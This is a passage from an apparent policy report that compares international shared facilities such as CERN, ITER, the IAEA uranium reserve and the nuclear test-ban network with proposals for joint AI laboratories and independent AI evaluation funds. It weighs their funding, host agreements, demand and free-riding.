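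ITER's delay is also hard to judge from the dates alone, because the 2024 schedule changed what the reactor will be able to do when it starts. Under the 2016 schedule, ITER would have produced a brief, low-energy plasma in 2025 and then stopped for years while more equipment was installed. Pietro Barabaschi, who became director general in 2022, dropped this step. The reactor will now be more complete when it starts, so it can do useful research from the beginning. As a result, operation starts nine years later than planned, but the use of full fusion fuel is delayed by only four. The new plan also allows time to test some magnets at low temperature before installation, and replaces the reactor's planned beryllium lining with tungsten because beryllium is toxic.

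ITER's problems also had causes other than in-kind supply. No one had built a fusion reactor of this size, and the first estimates were too low. The pandemic closed factories and slowed shipments. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator held back its approval for further assembly because of the vessel's dimensions, radiation shielding and the weight on the building's foundations. A reactor with one owner might also have faced the shielding and weight problems.

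The US government alone paid cash for the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory for fusion research. It opened in 2009, years late and at about three times its original price, so a first-of-a-kind machine can run far over budget without in-kind contributions. Such contributions probably made ITER's problems slower and more expensive to fix, but nobody can say by how many years, because there is no cash-funded ITER to compare it with.

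### Europe's joint AI laboratory

A new European AI project combines features of both models. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

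The founders put its initial resources at over €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a German retail group, have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. The launch statement does not give each company's share or the amount of cash. The laboratory could therefore have plenty of computing but still struggle to pay researchers.

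The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At a hypothetical €2 an hour, the 500 million hours would be worth €1 billion. But subtracting the private €800 million from the announced total leaves just over €200 million, or about 40 cents an hour if all of it were public computing. The announced total must therefore include these hours at a very low price or exclude most of them, perhaps because the governments have not yet committed them.

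Computing time is easier to share than a steel vessel, but donated time can still be unsuitable. Software written for one company's chips may need months of work to run well on another's. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so a laboratory cannot assemble one from spare hours in Finland, Italy and Poland. Libnanews says the value of the offer depends on which machines the states provide and whether enough processors can work together. The founders have not named the sites or divided the hours between countries. A cash reserve, which helped at ITER, would let the laboratory rent computing when a donated machine did not suit an experiment.

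EFAI will have two bodies. The first is a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form under EU law, which the states are preparing to hold the public computing capacity. The consortium will own the second, the laboratory itself, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing among them. This formally gives the laboratory control over its research, much as CERN's managers have, but the states keep the computers, and each must still approve its participation under national procedures. The laboratory is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

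Libnanews lists EFAI's planned fields of work as models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* lists much the same fields and describes a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. Earlier plans for a similar project, reported in MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, gave priority to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents, robots and models of the physical world. EFAI's announced work does not include safety testing of other developers' models. Its billion is research money, so it would be misleading to compare it with the budgets of Britain's and America's AI institutes or count it as European spending on evaluation.

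The plans of an earlier Franco-German project, from which EFAI seems to have grown, come closest to stating a safety aim. *Frontier AI initiative*, a comment by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that the project's founders wanted models that were "more reliable" as well as more capable. CFG urged them to define reliable models as ones that people can interpret, that withstand faults and attacks, and that leave humans in control. Such research might produce better evaluation methods, but it would not show a government whether somebody else's new model is dangerous.

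CFG expected that project to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Nothing has been built yet, and if EFAI is the project's successor, operations will start more than a year later than supporters had hoped.

The laboratory could still help evaluators by giving AI institutes full access to the internals of the models it trains. It will control these models, so it would not need a private developer's permission. Evaluators could practise on them and check whether tests that use only questions and answers miss anything. The founders would need to agree on this access early, because they have not yet chosen the licences for the laboratory's models and results, and companies that help pay for a model may want to keep it private.

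### Three designs with safety in mind

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, design a laboratory for states that have decided to face the risks of highly advanced AI together. They compare it with a national "Manhattan Project", in which one country would race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). Their laboratory would develop AI under joint supervision, protect its research secrets, and have a plan for recognising and responding to a threat to global security.

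The paper's model for this is the biosafety level 4 laboratory, where scientists handle the most dangerous viruses, rather than CERN. These laboratories control who enters, what leaves and who may approve an experiment. An AI laboratory could use similar rules. For example, two people might have to approve any copy of a model's weights, and a committee could stop a training run when a test revealed a dangerous ability. The comparison is less useful for funding, because national governments pay for most such laboratories. States that followed this design would still have to choose between a funding formula like CERN's and a division of parts like ITER's.

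Unlike most of the shared AI facilities that governments have discussed, a joint laboratory of this kind would build the models it tests. This would solve the problem of access to its own models, but not to those that private companies continue to build outside it, unless member states also restrict those companies.

In 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a consortium to coordinate tests by developers and outside evaluators, which would be a much lighter arrangement than a joint laboratory. Having developers as members should make access easier to arrange, but it would also give them a say in how evaluators test them. The proposal did not settle who would pay.

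In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worry that small evaluators depend on the companies whose models they test. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. They propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund, not the company, would choose and pay the assessor.

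On the proposal's figures, a company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Five such companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million a year. AISI's yearly budget falls within that range, so the fund could pay for substantial testing while costing each company only about 0.05% of what it spends.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for a charge, though. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own, so it might pay almost nothing while the cloud company paid a great deal, partly for machines that serve ordinary business customers. A charge on the computing used to train and run each developer's models would match the risk more closely, although somebody would have to check the companies' figures.

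An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The proposal sets out several rules to protect the assessors' independence:

- assessors must meet published standards of experience and security
- an assessor that works with one company must rotate to another after a set period
- assessors can report attempted interference through a protected channel
- companies that retaliate against an assessor face sanctions

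The proposal names no host country and does not require a building, since assessors could work from their own offices or through secure connections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. This would be a quick way to start, but the payments would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing. It could also keep paying but refuse an assessor access.

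In the longer term, Koivula and Tlaie want to give companies other reasons to take part, through accredited standards, lower insurance premiums for companies with credible assessments, and liability laws that make developers pay for harm. They acknowledge that insurers would find premiums hard to set because an AI disaster could affect many customers at once. One of the two was a fellow at SaferAI, which has since joined the consortium that won the EU's contract on weapons risks. Organisations like SaferAI would probably receive money from such a fund. The fund's founders should therefore probably ask people outside the evaluation business to write the rules for choosing assessors, though this link does not weaken the argument about conflicts of interest.

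Without waiting for a voluntary scheme, governments could pass a law that uses the same structure but makes the contribution compulsory and lets a public body choose the assessor. In an international version, each state could collect the charge from its own companies and pay it into a common fund. The fund's revenue would then depend on the size of the AI industry instead of national income. Most of it would come from American firms, which would give the US government strong influence over how the fund spent it.

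### Objections to a joint laboratory

Particle accelerators can remain useful for decades. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started in 1959 and still helps supply particles to the LHC, which runs in a tunnel dug for an earlier machine. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a laboratory that took as long to build as ITER would open with obsolete chips. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that continued, a budget that covered the full cost of a leading model in the first year would cover less than 1 per cent of the cost of one four years later.

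Supporters have a fair reply on hardware. EFAI plans to reserve time on public computers instead of building its own data centre, and CFG wanted its forerunner to use the EU's planned gigafactories. The laboratory can then move to newer machines when its hosts buy them. This does not solve the problem of rising costs, which CFG cites as a reason to start quickly. EFAI may avoid some of the increase by working on new methods that do not need the largest training runs. A laboratory that only evaluated models would need even less computing, because others would have paid for the training.

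A more basic difference from CERN is that a joint AI laboratory would need to keep some of its work secret. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a weapon could not accept those terms. CFG suggests several levels of security for its proposed "CERN for AI", with openness where responsible and protection where necessary. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which work belongs at which level. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' containment rules would help prevent leaks, but strict rules could also make the laboratory less attractive to researchers who want to publish.

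States and companies also compete over AI far more directly than over particle physics, because a new AI model may earn billions or give an army an advantage. Supporters of a joint AI laboratory can point to ITER, which grew out of a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 and kept Russia as a member after the country invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia shipped one of the reactor's ring magnets from St Petersburg later that year. CERN, which depended less on Russian parts, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. In-kind contributions may therefore keep rivals cooperating when relations are bad, because each needs parts the others make.

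However, fusion power was decades away from making money, which made it easier to share. The AI proposals mostly avoid rivalry by inviting friendly countries. CFG favours partnerships with "like-minded" countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. It also argues that a non-profit laboratory would be free of the commercial and geopolitical pressure to release models quickly. That may be true inside the laboratory, but the governments behind EFAI want the laboratory partly to catch up with the United States and China, and they could lose patience with a director who held back a successful model for safety reasons.

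The last objection is that a laboratory with the best models and a great deal of computing would give its controllers too much power and be a single target for spies. Supporters answer that a national project may be worse, since it would leave the same power with one government. CFG's plan for a "CERN for AI" also includes an agreed way to share the benefits among the participating governments and businesses, and up to five computing sites separate from the main research centre.

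Those safeguards depend on the voting rules. CFG advises against requiring consensus because consensus has slowed earlier European ventures, and ITER's experience with design changes supports this advice. But a small member that can be outvoted cannot stop the laboratory from being used in ways it considers dangerous. A compromise would let a simple majority decide budgets, hiring and purchases, but require a much larger majority to train a more powerful model or release its weights. A laboratory that only tested models would need fewer such protections, because it would have no powerful model of its own to misuse.

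## Why some facilities are built and used and others are not

Ten hand-picked cases can suggest why shared facilities fail but not how often, because a facility's outcome affects whether it gets picked. The ten include CERN, which is well known because it succeeded, and the Moscow warning centre, which is instructive because it never opened. Studies of larger samples give a better idea of how often failure happens, although they count organisations and treaties rather than laboratories or response teams.

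### What larger samples show

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ended by 2015. The count covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counted as ended if its members dissolved, merged or replaced it, its treaty expired, or it showed no activity for ten years.

The 218 organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them lasted less than a decade. But the 39 per cent figure overstates how much cooperation stopped, because successors replaced 61 of the organisations and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. The work may therefore have continued in almost half of the cases. Another 48 organisations ended through disuse, which is the closest parallel to an idle facility.

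*What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of organisations ending. Size also seems to help them survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds that major organisations end much less often than minor ones, and that only 21 major ones have ended since 1815. This favours facilities that belong to an established body. The IAEA owns the uranium reserve and runs the accident centre, and it would survive even if nobody used either.

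An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) scored 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, year by year between 1948 and 2013. An organisation was alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from factors such as their wealth and distance apart. A "zombie" remained active, but its members traded less than predicted. A dead organisation was inactive or missing from the main yearbook of international organisations. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

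The trade test is crude, as Gray acknowledges. Members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation, and an organisation that fails on trade may do good work in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, made little progress on trade but became a respected peacekeeper.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that US State Department staff receive for working there. In Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean Community has its secretariat, the supplement was 25 per cent in 2007. A 2012 report commissioned by the Community found that young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. Hardship pay is a better measure of a city than of the people who work in it,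 and Gray's figures for it start only in 1997. Even so, the founders of a joint AI laboratory should take the finding seriously, because they would be competing for staff with AI companies as well as national institutes. The Caribbean governments chose Georgetown partly to honour Guyana's prime minister, and choosing a site for a similar reason could make it harder for an AI laboratory to recruit and keep staff.

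The evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims is less encouraging. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review they published with colleagues in 2022. According to Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that the team could combine the results of about 82 of these studies and analysed 53 treaties.

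The review found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no clear difference. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some of these treaties may work but lack rigorous studies to prove it. The 53 treaties reviewed are those that researchers happened to study, so they may not be typical.

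None of this research measures shared facilities directly. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the plan for the treaty review, gives economic growth, health and trade flows as examples of outcomes. A review of this kind could find that a treaty had no effect on such outcomes even if its laboratory was in regular use. In the studies of organisations, a body could appear active because it has held meetings for decades, even if it never opened the laboratory it promised.

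Both samples also leave out projects that failed early. Neither would include the Moscow centre, because it had two member states and never acquired a secretariat. Suppose 100 agreements each promised a facility, and 40 of the facilities never opened, 30 opened but stood idle, and 30 were busy. A study of the 60 that opened would put the success rate at 50 per cent, when the true rate was 30 per cent. To find the true rate, researchers would have to list every agreement from a given period that promised a facility, and check what had become of each facility five and ten years later.

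### The ten cases side by side

| Case | Money secured at signature | Host terms settled | Routine demand | Control over what it tests or handles | Built | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agreements of 2026 | Only a duty to pay under the WAICO treaty | Shanghai chosen for WAICO | Unclear | No, developers decide | No laboratory | Too early to tell |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | No, each institute pays its own costs | Not needed | Some | Only for open-weight models | No shared building | Three tests |
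| EU testing facilities | Yes, for product testing | Yes, at existing laboratories | Yes, but with subsidies | Firms bring their products; the law gives access to some models | Product sites yes, frontier evaluator planned | Yes, but full-price demand unknown |
| Moscow warning centre | No, "subject to the availability of funds" | No | Yes, regular launches | Each side chooses what to share | No | No |
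| Nuclear-test monitoring | Yes, signatories owe contributions | In under half of the host countries | Yes, daily recordings | Yes for signals, no for inspections | 307 of 337 facilities | Yes |
| Help after nuclear accidents | No, states fund their own teams | Default terms in the convention | Little | The state in trouble decides | Yes | 23 missions in 16 years |
| Uranium reserve | Yes, before approval | Yes, after almost five years | None expected | Yes | Yes | No known withdrawals |
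| Military airlift | Yes, through declared hours | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with flight permits | Yes | Heavily |
| EU cyber reserve | Yes, from an EU programme | No site needed | Unclear | Victims' networks only | Partly, contracts still being added | One known deployment |
| CERN and ITER | Yes, in cash or parts | Yes | Yes, from researchers | Yes | CERN yes, ITER unfinished | CERN yes, ITER not yet |

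All six cases with secured funding produced something, though the results range from a busy air wing to an unfinished reactor. None of the other four led to a new jointly funded building. The joint tests and the accident network rely mainly on staff whom governments already employ.

Early funding may partly be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of success, because governments committed to a facility are more likely both to fund it early and to push it past later obstacles. The uranium reserve helps separate the effect of money from that of commitment, because a private donor's pledge came first and may have drawn in the governments' money.

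### Money and host terms

Uncertain funding is a convincing explanation for some of the differences. The test-ban network is the best evidence for this, since signatories had to contribute before their treaty was in force and built more than 90 per cent of the planned facilities. The joint tests by AI institutes are evidence against it, because the institutes completed three without a common budget. However, a laboratory with its own employees could not rely on borrowed staff and computing for long.

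Funding does not guarantee that a facility will be ready quickly, as the ten-year wait for the uranium reserve's first delivery showed. Once negotiators have secured a budget, they should therefore start on the host-state agreement at once instead of treating the project as nearly finished.

The Moscow centre, with its disputes over tax and liability, is the clearest example of unsettled host terms. The test-ban network is the best counterexample. Its stations mostly work although fewer than half of the host countries have a facility agreement in force, and a dispute with one host cannot stop the hundreds of stations elsewhere.

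A host's terms are most dangerous to a project that has only one site and offers the host little. An AI laboratory could reduce the risk by choosing its host through a competition and requiring every bidder, before the vote, to accept standard terms on tax, liability and access.

### Demand, national alternatives and rivalry

Routine demand explains whether facilities are used much better than it explains whether they are built. The C-17s in Hungary fit this explanation well, because their owners need to move troops and equipment even in a quiet year. Officers at the Moscow centre would also have had plenty to report, because both countries regularly launched missiles and space rockets, but the governments never opened the centre. Donors built the uranium reserve even though they knew it might never make a sale.

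Even where demand exists, a country may ignore a shared facility because it has a good one of its own. Japan fits this explanation best, since it could turn to its own nuclear industry and its allies after the Fukushima accident. The shared C-17s are evidence against it, because the United States took almost a third of the declared hours despite already having a large C-17 fleet. It presumably wanted its allies to carry more of their own equipment. A powerful state may therefore support a facility it hardly needs if the facility makes its partners more useful.

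Rivalry between members is another possible explanation for the Moscow centre's problems, since disputes over Yugoslavia and missile defence interrupted or slowed the work. The test-ban network is again a counterexample, because its paying members include rivals. Rivals can apparently share a facility if each receives the same data and none has to trust another's officers.

Gray's results on rivalry are mixed. In some of her models, organisations whose members had more armed disputes with one another were more likely to be zombies. The link was no longer statistically clear once a model included both the staff's authority and the appeal of the headquarters city. It is still plausible, because a government may stop cooperating with a rival but keep its seat to watch the rival.

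Either host terms or rivalry could explain why the Moscow centre failed. But the same rivals ran the temporary centre in Colorado, so rivalry alone probably didn't stop the Moscow project, though it probably made the dispute harder to settle.

### Why governments sign without paying

Governments may want a facility and still not pay for it, because each hopes that others will. Suppose a laboratory costs 30 million a year and is worth 5 million a year to each of ten states. Together they gain 50 million, so the laboratory is worth building. If they split the cost equally, each pays 3 million and comes out 2 million ahead. But a state that lets the other nine pay, which economists call free-riding, gains the full 5 million, while a state that pays alone loses 25 million. Signing the agreement costs almost nothing and keeps a state's place in the project while it waits to see who pays.

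One solution is for a state that values the facility highly to pay for it alone, as Russia did with its uranium reserve at Angarsk. Another is to limit the benefit to states that pay, which is easy with flight hours and harder with published test results. Governments could also sign a conditional pledge, under which no state owes anything until states responsible for, say, 80 per cent of the budget have committed. That would remove the fear of paying alone, but states would still be tempted to let others make up the 80 per cent.

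Large groups will probably find it harder to agree on firm payment rules. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a text gets weaker as more countries have to agree to it. According to Nautilus, groups of fewer than about five countries had this advantage. However, organisations with many members have historically survived longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members. A few states could therefore write firm payment rules first and let others join on the same terms, as CERN's founders did.

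The free-riding explanation assumes that governments want the facility, but some may want only to sign the agreement. Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, argues from the history of forest negotiations that governments feel unable to abandon failed initiatives and so create hollow institutions, including some "decoys" that serve to prevent real regulation. For example, a government that opposed compulsory AI testing could support a voluntary repository and then argue that the problem was already being dealt with. There is no direct evidence that any signatory of the 2026 agreements did this.

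The treaty review offers some support for the idea that governments can benefit just from signing a treaty. In the review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more harmful effects than any other treaty, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit, knowing that they would face few consequences for breaking their promises. The statistical association does not prove that this was their intention.

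Signing a treaty can also have real benefits. The studies in the review found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from later legal stages. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiation itself may change how governments behave. Officials who spend months drafting a text on AI incidents learn who their counterparts are and what worries them, and they keep that knowledge even if nobody funds a response centre.

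Gray rejects the view that states usually design organisations to fail. She points out that states are unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for a body they expect to achieve nothing, particularly when no one obliges them to create it. A facility that looks like a sham today may therefore have been founded sincerely. Georgetown, for example, was a reasonable choice for the Caribbean secretariat because Guyana was then fairly prosperous.

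This is a good reply for organisations that have opened, but it is much weaker for agreements that are signed but not carried out. A government that never rents the building avoids the expense that Gray treats as evidence of good faith. The Moscow centre is an ambiguous case. Steinbruner thought officials regarded the original promise as largely symbolic, yet both governments were still negotiating in 2008.

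The most useful test of a government's good faith is its first budget after signing. A minister who intends to build a facility can at least ask for money to choose a site and hire a small team. If several signatories make no such request in two successive budgets, the others should assume those governments will not pay, and either redesign the project for fewer members or drop it.

### What matters most for AI

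National alternatives probably matter most for AI evaluation. Britain and the United States, which have their own institutes, would bring the most to a shared laboratory but need it least. Countries without an institute need it more, but many would struggle to fund it and have little influence over developers. The American share in the C-17s suggests that one way to interest the stronger governments is to show them that better-equipped partners would be useful. For instance, an allied laboratory could test safeguards in languages that British and American evaluators do not speak.

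Control over what a facility tests may matter more for AI evaluation than any of the five explanations, none of which covers it. An AI testing laboratory could have a full budget, a willing host and many requests from members, and still have no unreleased model to test. Governments should therefore negotiate access before they pay for a building, or begin with open-weight models and keep the staff small until developers or legislators grant more access.

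For AI incidents, weak routine demand is the bigger problem. A team that waits for rare emergencies loses its skills, and ministries begin to question its cost. Attention can also slip, as the nuclear contact points' poor response to test messages shows. An AI team could reduce this problem by using the time between incidents for training, as the EU's cyber reserve does.

Rivalry will also limit what the United States and China tell each other, but it need not stop them from communicating. Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle regular arms-control messages, so they use the equipment even when there is no crisis. The two countries could likewise exchange weekly notices over the AI channel, even if there was usually nothing to report. Each side's duty officers would then handle about 50 messages from the other in the first year.
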